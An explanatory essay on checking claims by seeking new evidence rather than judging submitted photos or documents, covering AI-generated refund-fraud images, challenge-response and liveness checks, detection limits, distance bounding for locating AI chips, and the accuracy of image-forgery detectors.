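# Verifying claims by probing the world instead of judging the submitted evidence

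## What it means to inspect a submission and to probe the world

Verification means deciding whether a claim is true. Many claims come with a supporting *artifact*, such as a photo, document, recording, log or written report. *Artifact forensics* means judging the claim by looking for signs of forgery or inconsistency in the artifact. *Active probing* means acting on the world to produce new evidence and judging the claim by the result. The choice between them matters more than it did a few years ago because so much business now relies on images. The law firm Debevoise, in *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), lists passports, cheques, expense receipts and damaged cars among the things that companies accept as images, and notes that image generators can now fabricate such images photorealistically.

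Suppose a customer of an online shop asks for a $15 refund on a mug and sends a photo in which a crack runs from the rim to the base. The shop's AI refund agent must decide whether to grant it. Shops sometimes receive faked damage photos, as an incident entry in the OECD's *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026) records, but the agent does not know whether this is one. Many shops refund cheap goods without asking for them back because, as the trade magazine Practical Ecommerce explains, handling and inspection would cost more than the goods are worth. Shops that do this assume that the photo shows the actual product.

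The customer is claiming that a cracked mug exists, that it is the mug the shop sent, and that it cracked before delivery. The checks available to the agent address different parts of this claim, so they are hard to rank on a single scale.

### Looking at the photo

The agent can start by inspecting the submitted image. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 29 people who deal with refund disputes, 17 with experience on the merchants' side and 13 on the platforms' side (one had both). Some zoom in on edges and blocks of colour in Photoshop. Others ask whether the damage is physically plausible. A toy merchant distrusted a plastic phone case that had snapped neatly across the middle, and a platform worker distrusted eggshell cracks with very regular edges. Digiday describes a brand's boss who also caught a fake this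 way, because the rip in the fabric did not look like cotton fraying.

Next, interviewees look at the file's Exif metadata, the fields where a camera records the device and the time, though anyone with ordinary software can change them. A *provenance record* is signed data attached to a file that identifies the device or program that made the file and lists the edits that followed. It is harder to alter unnoticed than Exif metadata.

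Inspecting a submission gives evidence about the file, which can be authentic even when the claim is false. A customer who breaks an undamaged mug on purpose and photographs the pieces has a genuine photo, with correct metadata and, if the camera supports it, a valid signature. Zhang and colleagues heard of people who deliberately broke mirrors or tore holes in clothes to support false claims.

The agent can also err the other way. O'Hanlon (2026), in *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*, reports this concern from an insurance investigator. A more suspicious agent catches more fakes and turns away more honest customers, so the number of fakes it catches is a poor measure of its skill. Signal detection theory offers a better one, *sensitivity* or d′, which measures how well a judge separates true claims from false ones, apart from the judge's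 general readiness to accept. In the usual calculation,

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of true claims that the judge accepts, F is the share of false claims that the judge accepts, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. An agent that accepts 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones has a d′ of about 1.4. So does an agent that accepts 60% of true claims and 13% of false ones. The two are equally good at telling claims apart, and differ only in how strict they are.

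### Getting evidence that the customer did not send

The agent can write back and ask for another photo instead of studying the first one further. The new photo must be taken from directly above, with the mug's handle to the left and a slip of paper with a random code on it beside the mug. This is a *challenge-response check*. The checker makes an unpredictable request, and the claimant must answer it, usually within a time limit. The idea comes from computer authentication. The digital identity *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes a verifier that sends a random value, a claimant that combines it with a secret, and a verifier that then checks the result. Here, the broken mug takes the place of the secret. The check works to the extent that only somebody who has the mug can produce the picture.

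That assumption used to be fair, but image generators have weakened it. A platform worker told Zhang and colleagues that people who fake a first photo usually cannot fake more pictures and videos, and others said that generated objects look inconsistent from different angles. These are impressions from practice, and they hold only as long as generators have that weakness.

The code has to be unpredictable as well as new. NIST makes this distinction for the *nonce*, a value that a protocol never repeats with the same key but an attacker may still be able to guess. If the shop numbers its codes 1041, 1042, 1043, no code repeats, but a customer can work out next week's code and prepare the photo today.

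The agent could ask for live video instead. A *liveness test* checks that a live person or real scene is in front of the sensor now, rather than a recording or a synthetic stream. It can be defeated in two ways. In a *presentation attack*, the customer shows a false object to a genuine camera, such as a screen displaying a cracked mug, or an undamaged mug with a crack drawn on it. In an *injection attack*, the customer replaces the camera's signal with false data, for instance by using a program that poses as a webcam and streams a generated mug. NIST defines both terms for biometric checks on people, but they also apply to objects. According to NHI Management Group's *nist 800 63 4 raises the bar on digital identity assurance*, detecting a presentation attack means testing whether the capture is live and physical, while detecting an injection attack means looking for tampering with the camera,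 the data stream or the device. Software that only looks for the glare and flatness of a screen will therefore miss an injected video.

The agent can also query the courier's scan data directly, which might hold the parcel's weight, the time of each scan and any note of damage. The courier is an *independent channel*, a source of evidence that the claimant cannot influence and whose errors are not tied to errors in the artifact. This independence depends on the route the information takes, so if the customer sends a screenshot of the courier's damage note, the agent has another artifact to judge. WeLiveSecurity's *Beyond the screenshot* makes the general point that a screenshot is only an image of what appeared on a screen, and is weaker evidence than information from the service itself. If an email that seems to come from the courier confirms the damage, the agent can make an *out-of-band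 check*, which means confirming the message through a separate route it already trusts, such as the courier's phone number on file.

Finally, the agent can ask for the mug back. Inspecting it in the warehouse will show whether a cracked mug exists and, if the shop marks its goods, whether it is the one the shop sold. Some of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees use physical anti-counterfeiting codes because dishonest buyers send back counterfeits. But a returned mug may not show when it cracked.

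### Freshness, authenticity of the scene, and independence

It is easy to treat "stronger evidence" as a single quantity, but the checks above differ in three properties that come apart in practice.

*Freshness* means that the evidence was created after the checker's request, so nobody could have prepared it beforehand. *Authenticity of the scene* means that what the evidence depicts was really in front of the sensor, as depicted. *Independence* means that the evidence reached the checker through an independent channel.

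| Check | Fresh? | Is the scene authentic? | Independent of the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the pixels | No | May expose a fake; cannot rule one out | No |
| Read the provenance record | Usually not | Vouches for the file's origin, less for the scene | In part, if the customer cannot forge the signature |
| New photo with a random code | Yes | Only if the customer could not fake it in time | No |
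| Live video | Yes | Open to presentation and injection attacks | No |
| Courier's scan data | No | Covers the parcel; the mug is out of sight | Yes |
| Return of the mug | Yes | Yes, if the shop can identify its own mug | In part, since the customer packs the box |

A customer who receives the random code could type it into an image generator and send back a new picture of a cracked mug with the code beside it. The picture is fresh, but the mug does not exist and the evidence came entirely from the customer. A live video of a mug that really is cracked is better evidence because it is fresh and the scene is authentic. But it still comes through the customer's camera, so the customer could break the mug with a hammer and keep the hammer out of the frame.

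A photo can also show an authentic scene and be stale. Suppose the customer did receive a broken mug last year, photographed it, and now sends the same file about a new order. NIST's definition of authenticity on its own, that data originated from its purported source, does not help here, because the file did come from the customer's camera. Nor does a signature: NIST states that digital signatures protect authenticity and integrity but do not protect against replay, where an attacker sends again something captured earlier. (The definition also leaves the scene open. A camera will sign a photo of a screen as readily as a photo of a mug.)

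Engineers who work on *remote attestation*, in which a device supplies evidence about its own state, have the same problem with old evidence. Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols*, note that current systems commonly solve it with a nonce. When a device signs its evidence and the nonce together, nobody can swap either without breaking the signature. The slip of paper in the photo serves as a nonce, but nothing binds it to the mug, so an editor can paste one beside the other.

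By contrast, the customer cannot alter the courier's scans, but the scans show the outside of the parcel as it was on Tuesday. If the agent phones the courier today, the clerk will still be reading Tuesday's entry, so the agent should ask when someone made the observation and ignore the date of the reply.

Independence can also fail less visibly, when the evidence and the claim share an origin. Suppose the shop's database lists the order as "arrived damaged" because a chatbot filled in the field from the customer's complaint. An agent that checks the database then finds only the customer's original claim, though the entry looks like confirmation because the customer has no access to the database.

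### What probing costs, and when it is impossible

When a customer makes a claim about a $15 mug, the cost of a check can decide whether the check is worth making. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of such claims are false and a probe exposes 80% of the false ones. The probe then saves the shop an average of 0.05 × 0.80 × $15, or 60 cents, per claim. Requiring a return that costs $5 in postage and handling would lose money, but an automatic request for a photo with a code may cost a few cents. This calculation leaves out deterrence, which favours probing, and the irritation of honest customers, which counts against it.

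Platforms and merchants in China make much the same calculation. A platform worker told Zhang and colleagues that claims of up to 20 yuan for a refund without return are basically approved outright, and that the platform absorbs the loss. A fruit seller makes about one yuan on an order, too little to cover the labour of contesting a claim. Of the 17 merchant-side interviewees, 12 said that producing evidence was a far greater burden for them than requesting a refund is for a customer.

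Probing also takes time. Returning goods takes days, but some platforms lower merchants' scores if they don't answer within minutes. Platforms often pay out before the goods are back, and one merchant said the money is very hard to recover once a case is closed.

Probing can also expose private information. A video of the mug may show the customer's kitchen and anyone in it, and delivery records contain home addresses. A database of refund photos shared between platforms would help a shop check whether someone had already used the same picture elsewhere, but 10 of the 29 interviewees thought privacy rules were an obstacle to building one.

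Many probes also need the claimant's cooperation. Merchants told Zhang and colleagues that customers mostly decline to provide unboxing videos, or say they have already thrown the item away. Shopkeepers in Asia Business Daily's *Anyone Can Tell These Photos Are Strange* also complain that customers refuse to send videos. Honest customers throw away broken items too, so a refusal is evidence of dishonesty only to the extent that dishonest customers refuse more often than honest ones. Neither the interviews nor the newspaper's anecdotes establish how large that difference is.

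An agent cannot settle some questions with a new probe because they concern the past. A mug may have cracked in the van or on the kitchen floor, and the pieces can look the same. The agent can only look for evidence that already exists, such as a crushed box, a damage note by the driver, or a video of the mug at the packing table. One merchant in Zhang and colleagues' study keeps surveillance footage of every shipment for such disputes. Somebody has to make such records in advance for every parcel, including the great majority that nobody will ever dispute. Even this may not help with fresh food, since fruit can leave the warehouse in good condition and rot on the way.

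### Why AI agents now face the choice

Companies increasingly let software settle claims like this one. One person interviewed by Zhang and colleagues described an automated system that pays out on the basis of two pictures. An AI agent with tools can look at the pictures, but it can also message the customer, query the courier and book a return, so it has to choose between judging the submission and seeking other evidence.

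The same choice arises when the claimant is an AI agent. Suppose the refund agent reports that it has paid the customer $15. A *verifier agent*, an AI agent whose task is to decide whether a claim is true, can read that report for inconsistencies or look up the payment in the bank's ledger. The lookup is a probe, but tools can return false content too. Researchers therefore also measure an agent's *adoption rate*, how often false content returned by a tool is repeated in the agent's final answer.

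## What theory says a fresh question can and cannot establish

### Combining two checks with Bayes' rule

A checker who examines a photo and then asks a question has two pieces of evidence to combine. Bayes' rule gives the way to combine them, and it is easiest to use with odds. If 5% of refund claims are false, the odds that a given claim is false are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Each new piece of evidence changes those odds by multiplication:

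new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is false ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is true).

The part in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Evidence strongly supports the claim when this ratio is far below 1 and hardly matters when it is close to 1.

We can return to the shop and its cracked mugs, using invented figures and assuming for simplicity that every false claim comes with a fake photo. The shop runs each photo through a forensic detector that clears 90% of genuine photos. Forgers have adapted to the detector, so it now catches only 20% of fakes and clears the other 80%. The likelihood ratio for a cleared photo is 0.80 ÷ 0.90, or 0.89, which lowers the odds that the claim is false from 0.053 to 0.047. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives a probability of 4.5%, down from about 5%, so clearing the photo barely changes the shop's risk.

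The shop then asks for a new photo with a random code beside the mug. Suppose 95% of honest customers pass this challenge and 10% of forgers do. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or 0.105. The odds that a claim is false drop to 0.0049, so about 0.5% of the claims that pass both checks are false. These steps are easier to follow as counts, starting from 20,000 claims.

| Claims remaining | False | True | Share false |
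|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1,000 | 19,000 | 5.0% |
| Detector clears the photo | 800 | 17,100 | 4.5% |
| Customer also passes the challenge, with independent errors | 80 | 16,245 | 0.5% |
| Customer also passes the challenge, with correlated errors | 480 | 16,245 | 2.9% |

With independent errors, the challenge accounts for nearly all of the reduction in accepted false claims. Without the detector, 0.55% of the claims the shop accepted would be false instead of 0.49%, but it would turn away 950 honest customers instead of 2,755.

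The last row of the table shows the result when the errors are not independent. The second multiplication should use the pass rate among forgers whose photos the detector has already cleared. The shop can use the general rate of 10% only if forgers who beat the detector are no more likely than others to pass the challenge, which is doubtful because both depend on the quality of the forger's image generator. If forgers who beat the detector pass the challenge 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or 0.63, and the share of false claims falls only to 2.9%.

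The rates of 10% and 60% cannot describe the same group of forgers. If 10% of the 1,000 forgers pass the challenge, those 100 people are at most 12.5% of the 800 whose photos the detector cleared. Even at 12.5%, only 0.6% of accepted claims would be false. The damage in the last row therefore occurs when a shop has measured its 10% on weaker forgers than it now faces, for instance in a trial with last year's generators.

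A check of the courier's records is less exposed to this problem. A better image generator helps a forger fake the photo and perhaps the code, but it does not change the parcel weight the courier recorded. The multiplication depends on whether the same cause could defeat both checks, and the number of checks is a poor guide to that.

### The limit on judging a file alone

The invented detector is bad, and how much better a detector can be depends on how much fakes differ from genuine photos. This difference can be measured by the *total variation distance*, δ, between the distributions of fake and genuine photos. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. δ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

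A limit on every detector follows almost at once. Whatever its inner workings, a detector flags some set of possible photos. Its true positive rate is the probability that a fake falls in that set, and its false positive rate is the probability that a genuine photo does. Since δ is the largest gap for any set,

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + δ.

The shop's detector flags 20% of fakes and 10% of genuine photos. If δ is 0.1, no detector with the same false-alarm rate can catch more fakes. Catching 90% of fakes at that rate would require a δ of at least 0.8.

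Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this limit into a bound on the AUROC, a common score for detectors. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate as its threshold changes. It equals the chance that a random fake looks more suspicious to the detector than a random genuine item, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. Under the limit above, the curve can lie at most δ above the diagonal until it reaches the top of the plot. The area under that line gives

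AUROC ≤ 1/2 + δ − δ²/2.

When δ is 0.1, the best possible score is about 0.6. The paper is about text, but the theorem holds for any two distributions, including distributions of photos.

The theorem does not establish whether δ is small. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that it shrinks as generators improve, and they estimated the distance between real web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Because full texts have too many possible forms to count, they sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The measured distance fell consistently as the model grew. This is suggestive, but grouping words can only hide differences, so the true distance is at least as large as the measured one and may not fall at the same pace.

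Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound and object to the pessimism. It applies to a single sample, and a checker often has many. A social media account suspected of being a bot may have hundreds of posts. If every post comes from the same source, small differences accumulate, and the total variation distance between *collections* of posts approaches 1 exponentially fast. They put the number of samples needed at the order of

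(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − target AUROC)).

Reaching a target of 0.9 takes around 230 samples when δ is 0.1 and around 23,000 when δ is 0.01, up to a constant factor. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that a longer text also helps.

So the reply is correct for bot accounts but is of little use to the shop, which has only one photo of one mug. The shop could ask for more, but that would be probing rather than judging the submission.

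The same inequality applies to a challenge, but the two distributions are now honest customers' answers and forgers' answers. If 95% of honest customers and 10% of forgers pass, the total variation distance between their answers is at least 0.85, even if the distance between their original photos was only 0.1. A generator that can put any code beside any mug within the time limit shrinks the distance between answers too.

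### Questions that a cheat cannot answer

Ideally, a checker would ask a question that no cheat could answer reliably, however good the cheat's tools. Such questions exist in the mathematical theory of *interactive proofs*, where a verifier with limited computing power questions a powerful but untrusted prover.

The usual example concerns graphs, which are sets of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if somebody can turn one into the other just by relabelling the dots. A prover who wants to show that two graphs are isomorphic can hand over the relabelling. Suppose instead that the prover claims graphs A and B are *not* isomorphic. It is less obvious what to hand over, but the verifier can check the claim with a game:

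1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose A or B.
2. The verifier relabels the dots of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover must say whether it came from A or B.

If the claim is true, the scrambled graph is isomorphic to only one of the originals, so a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell which one was scrambled. If the claim is false, scrambled copies of A and B have exactly the same distribution, so the scrambled graph carries no information about the coin flip and the prover is right half the time. With a new coin flip in each round, a cheating prover passes *k* rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds.

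The game is secure only if the coin flip is hidden from the prover. A prover who saw it could answer correctly every time without knowing anything about the graphs. So could a prover who predicted it, which is why the verifier needs a new flip for every round. (Other protocols for this problem let the prover see the coins, but the verifier asks a different question in them.) In the forensic case, the checker has to distinguish two things that a forger has made nearly identical, whereas in this game a prover making a false claim has to distinguish two things that are exactly identical.

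Fresh questions work well for testing some physical claims. Suppose a supplier tells a shop that its mugs look different from counterfeits. The shop can show the supplier one mug at a time, chosen by a hidden coin flip, and ask which kind it is. A supplier who gets 20 out of 20 has shown that it can see some difference between the two kinds of mug shown. The difference might still be a scratch on one mug rather than anything about counterfeits, so the shop should use many mugs of each kind.

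The theory applies less well to the refund photo, because a false claim about a mug only makes the right photo harder to produce, whereas a false claim about graphs makes the right answer impossible to know. Experiments are needed to measure how much harder it is to produce the photo when the claim is false.

Repeating the challenge is also less effective. If the 10% of forgers who pass are the 10% with good software, they will pass the next challenge as well, so sending ten codes will stop no more forgers than sending one. Repetition also rejects more honest customers, because they sometimes make mistakes. If each passes a round with probability 0.95, and the rounds are independent, only 77% will pass five in a row. A shop that wants more certainty would do better to check in a different way, such as by asking the courier, than to send another code.

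Finally, even a perfect answer establishes only what the question tests, and no new photo of a cracked mug shows who cracked it.

### Relaying and distance bounding

A cheat who cannot answer a challenge may be able to get the answer from someone else. This doesn't work in the graph game, because no accomplice can recover the coin either. But a customer with an undamaged mug could forward the shop's request to a friend who has a broken one of the same model, and the friend could write the code on a slip of paper and take the photo. The photo would be fresh and show a mug that is really broken, but the customer's claim would still be false.

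Passing a challenge to someone who can answer it is called *relaying*, and cryptography alone does not prevent it. Thieves use relaying on cars with keyless entry. One thief stands by the car and another stands near the house where the key is. Their radios carry the car's challenge to the key and the key's reply back to the car. The reply is correct because the real key produced it, so the thieves never need to learn the secret stored in the key.

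*Distance bounding* uses time to limit how far away the answer can have come from. No signal travels faster than light, so

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A relay can add delay but not remove it. The challenge must be unpredictable, since otherwise a distant device could send its reply early and seem close. The reply must also depend on a secret that only the right device holds, or any nearby machine could answer in its place.

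The checker has to allow for the time the device takes to compute its reply. At the speed of light, each extra microsecond adds 150 metres to the bound, so a car and its key need very fast electronics. A person who takes one second to respond adds 150,000 km, several times the circumference of the Earth. A one-minute limit on the mug photo can therefore make forgery harder, but it cannot show that the photo came from the customer's kitchen.

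### Locating AI chips by reply time

Distance bounding works better when both parties are machines and the question is roughly which country one of them is in. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers moved more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*. An owner who says that a chip is in Malaysia can offer invoices, photos or a video tour, but all of this evidence comes through the owner. GPS is not a good alternative because attackers can spoof it and its signals often cannot get through the walls of data centres, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

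The alternative is to ping the chip. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a signal, the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips.

Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so the signal travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, and the chip is within 1,500 km. It cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur. Internet signals travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Using that speed would tighten the bound to 1,000 km, but the tighter bound holds only if the smuggler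 has no faster link, such as a radio relay.

A fast reply rules out distant places, but a slow one does not show that the chip is far away. If a chip is in Malaysia as claimed but congestion makes its reply take 40 ms, the bound grows to 6,000 km, which includes most of China. The regulator then has a reason to look further but no proof of smuggling. Several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must lie within the distance bound from each one.

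The method also locates the secret key and infers the chip's location from that. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access may be able to extract the key from the chip. A cheap computer in Malaysia could then answer the pings on time while the chip runs in China. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead, and they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. Even a sound location check doesn't show who is using the chip, since a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet.

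The most thorough comparison of methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. It judged methods on whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Co-author Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating chips all fell short on security. CSET also warns that location checks have "significant shortcomings" and expects them mainly to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs. It recommends that a certified third party run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

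As of early December 2026, US law does not require any of this, but the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing. On December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

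However, the Act may not lead to pings. According to Newsroom America, the draft lists facility inspections and company attestations as alternatives to pings, and an attestation is just the claimant's own word. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement, and describes the on-site audits as "periodic". Rehman (2026), writing as a non-lawyer in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspectors must come at random or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise move incriminating items first. As with the hidden coin, an owner who can predict the inspection can prepare for it.

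Industry practice is moving ahead of the law. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia gave no start date. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and combines communication delays with data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The delays are harder to fake than the server data, at least where the customer controls the server. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. By the formula above, a bound that tight needs a nearby landmark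 and a round trip of about 0.2 ms. A much looser bound is often enough for export controls, though less so near a border.

### When a probe is worth its cost

A probe can be informative and still not worth making. Decision theorists define the *value of information* as how much a checker's expected loss falls if the checker sees the result before deciding. A probe is worth making if this value outweighs the time, money and other resources it takes. A probe therefore has no value if the checker would make the same decision whatever the result.

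Return to the $15 mug, after the detector has cleared the photo and the chance of a false claim is 4.5%. Suppose that refusing an honest customer costs the shop $5 in lost goodwill. Without a further check, paying is clearly better than refusing, at an expected loss of 67 cents. With the challenge, and independent errors, the shop would pay customers who pass and consider refusing those who fail:

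- Out of 100 claims, about 4.0 are false and fail the challenge. Refusing them saves 4.0 × $15, or $60.
- About 4.8 are honest and fail the challenge. Refusing them costs 4.8 × $5, or $24.

The value of the challenge is the difference, about 36 cents per claim, so an automatic request that costs five cents is worth sending. The $5 return is still too expensive, because even an infallible one could save the shop only 67 cents.

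The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the fakes that beat the detector pass the challenge 60% of the time, the challenge's value drops from 36 cents to 3, and the five-cent request loses money. If losing an honest customer costs $20 instead of $5, the challenge is worth nothing even with independent errors. More than half of the customers who fail it are honest, so the shop should pay them anyway, and the challenge doesn't change its decision. Higher stakes make the challenge more valuable. For a $600 laptop, with a $200 loss for refusing an honest customer, every amount is 40 times larger and the same challenge is worth almost $15.

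Like the earlier estimate for the mug, this calculation leaves out deterrence. If challenges deter some forgers, a probe can be worthwhile across many claims even if it isn't for any single one. That effect is weak if a forger who fails only goes without the refund, because the forger then loses nothing by trying. A developer can also make probing artificially less worthwhile for an AI agent by penalizing each tool call during training, however much a mistake would harm its users.

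When several probes are available, the rule is often to use a cheap one first and an expensive one only if the first result leaves the decision open. CSET recommends this for chips, with pings for routine checks and physical inspections to follow up leads. Feldgoise told Tavenner that CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. But a slow reply to a ping may only mean that the network is congested, whereas an inspector can see whether the chip is there.

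## Experiments on detecting fakes from the file alone

The shop's detector in the earlier calculations is imaginary. Real detectors range from no better than guessing to much better. Some use methods that forensic analysts developed before AI image generators existed, to match photos to cameras and to expose retouching.

### Traces left by cameras, software and generators

Every camera sensor has manufacturing flaws that make some pixels respond slightly more strongly to light than others. This pattern, called photo response non-uniformity (PRNU), stays the same from photo to photo and differs between sensors. *PRNU-Bench* (2025) describes the usual way to use it. An analyst runs a denoising filter over several photos from a known camera to separate the noise from the scene, and estimates the sensor's pattern from that noise. The analyst then extracts the noise from the disputed photo and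 measures how well it correlates with the sensor's pattern.

Phones complicate this because their software adds its own patterns. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) found diagonal patterns in several Galaxy models that cause false matches. *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (2026) found that the sensor's own pattern remains detectable. It proposes using other phones of the same model and software version as a reference, so that a pattern they all share does not count as a match. The shop can't use any of this to check a single refund claim because it has no other photos from the customer's phone.

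JPEG compression also leaves traces. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the detail in each. Saving the file again rounds the already rounded numbers, which leaves gaps in their distribution. If a customer pastes in a crack from another photo, the crack's blocks may not line up with those around it. But honest customers also crop photos and save them again, so signs of a second save are weak evidence of fraud.

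Many image generators build a small image and then enlarge it, which leaves characteristic traces because neighbouring pixels come to depend on each other in regular ways. Early detectors looked for the resulting checkerboard patterns and for regular peaks in the image's frequency spectrum (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026, *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*). To expose such traces, a detector can shrink an image to half its size, enlarge it again and subtract the result from the original, which removes most of the scene and leaves the fine detail. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026, *AIGI-26*) propose a detector that uses this subtraction along with several other filters.

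An analyst can also test whether the scene is physically possible. When one lamp lights a scene, lines drawn from points on a shadow through the points that cast them should meet at the lamp. Lines that are parallel in the world, such as the edges of a building, should converge on a single vanishing point. *ControlVP* (2025) shows generated buildings that fail the second test, and offers a tool that corrects them. *GenShield* (2026) combines detection and correction of artifacts in one model. A forger can therefore use the same tests to repair a fake before sending it. And if a customer uses AI only to add a crack to a real photo, nearly all the lighting and perspective that these tests check is genuine.

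It is also hard to know whether an automated judge has learned physics. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) lists a possible shortcut for each kind of physical error. For example, a model that flags a missing shadow may only have detected the smoothing where someone erased it.

Most current detectors are neural networks that learn their own cues from large collections of genuine and generated images. They can learn any difference between the two collections, including an accidental one. If all the genuine images are JPEGs and all the fakes are PNGs, a network can get a perfect score by recognising the format. Ding and colleagues therefore saved every image as a JPEG and removed its metadata.

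### Scores on unfamiliar fakes

Deepfake detectors do worse outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from social media and from users of a detection platform. The AUROC of open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. After a fall of that size, a detector that had scored nearly perfectly would do little better than guessing. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that commercial tools did better, but none reached 90% accuracy.

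Newer generators have had a similar effect. Ding and colleagues collected 126,600 images from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026, and matched them with as many genuine photos. They ran 15 published detectors as released, and most scored close to 50%. Most of the errors were fakes accepted as genuine. AIDE, a detector from 2025, accepted 99.3% of the genuine photos but caught only 0.1% of the fakes. After retraining on 5% of the new images, AIDE reached 87.1% and Ding and colleagues' own detector 88.5%. The training and test images came from the same 26 generators, so these scores don't show how well the detectors would do on images from a new generator.

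Some detectors do much better than others on unfamiliar generators. The detector in *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) was trained on images from a single generator, yet scored 95% to 98% on collections of online images where most rivals scored 46% to 75%. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.934 on 14 generators released after December 2024, compared with 0.825 to 0.888 for rivals with the same training data. The theoretical limit on detection restricts detectors only when fakes are nearly identical to genuine images, and these results suggest that many fakes are not yet that similar.

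However, the source of the test images matters as much as the generator. Many collections of online fakes come from accounts and communities that openly share AI art. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead used news stories and fact-checks to find 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images in public circulation, many of them offered as evidence for false claims. They included an image only if they had specific evidence that it was fake, such as the creator's admission or the original photo. They added 638 genuine photos of similar subjects and tested 24 systems, which were either detectors built only to classify images or multimodal models, which handle both images and text.

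| System | Fakes caught | Genuine photos flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors (average of 10) | 28% | 12% | 58% |
| Forensic multimodal models (average of 6) | 39% | 18% | 60% |
| General multimodal models (average of 8) | 52% | 6% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best general model | 60% | 2% | 79% |
| FakeVLM, a forensic model | 67% | 50% | 58% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine photos accepted, so guessing scores 50%. All ten visual detectors scored lower here than their averages on eight earlier benchmarks. The largest drop was from 92% to 56%, and PE-518, the detector with the best earlier average, dropped from 95% to 61%. PE-518 had also scored between 91% and 99% on four earlier collections of online images, so a high score on such a collection does not guarantee a high score elsewhere.

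Small edits are a large part of the difficulty. Yu and colleagues had the original photos for 20 of the edited images, and for 17 of these pairs most systems accepted both versions. In one case, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photo and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems told the two versions apart. Twenty pairs is a small sample, but DIYPhotography's *This Is Why We Still Can’t Trust AI Image Detectors 100%* reports that tests by the *New York Times* also found a major weakness with images that mix real and AI-generated parts. A genuine photo of a mug with a generated crack is one such image.

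### Recompression and screenshots

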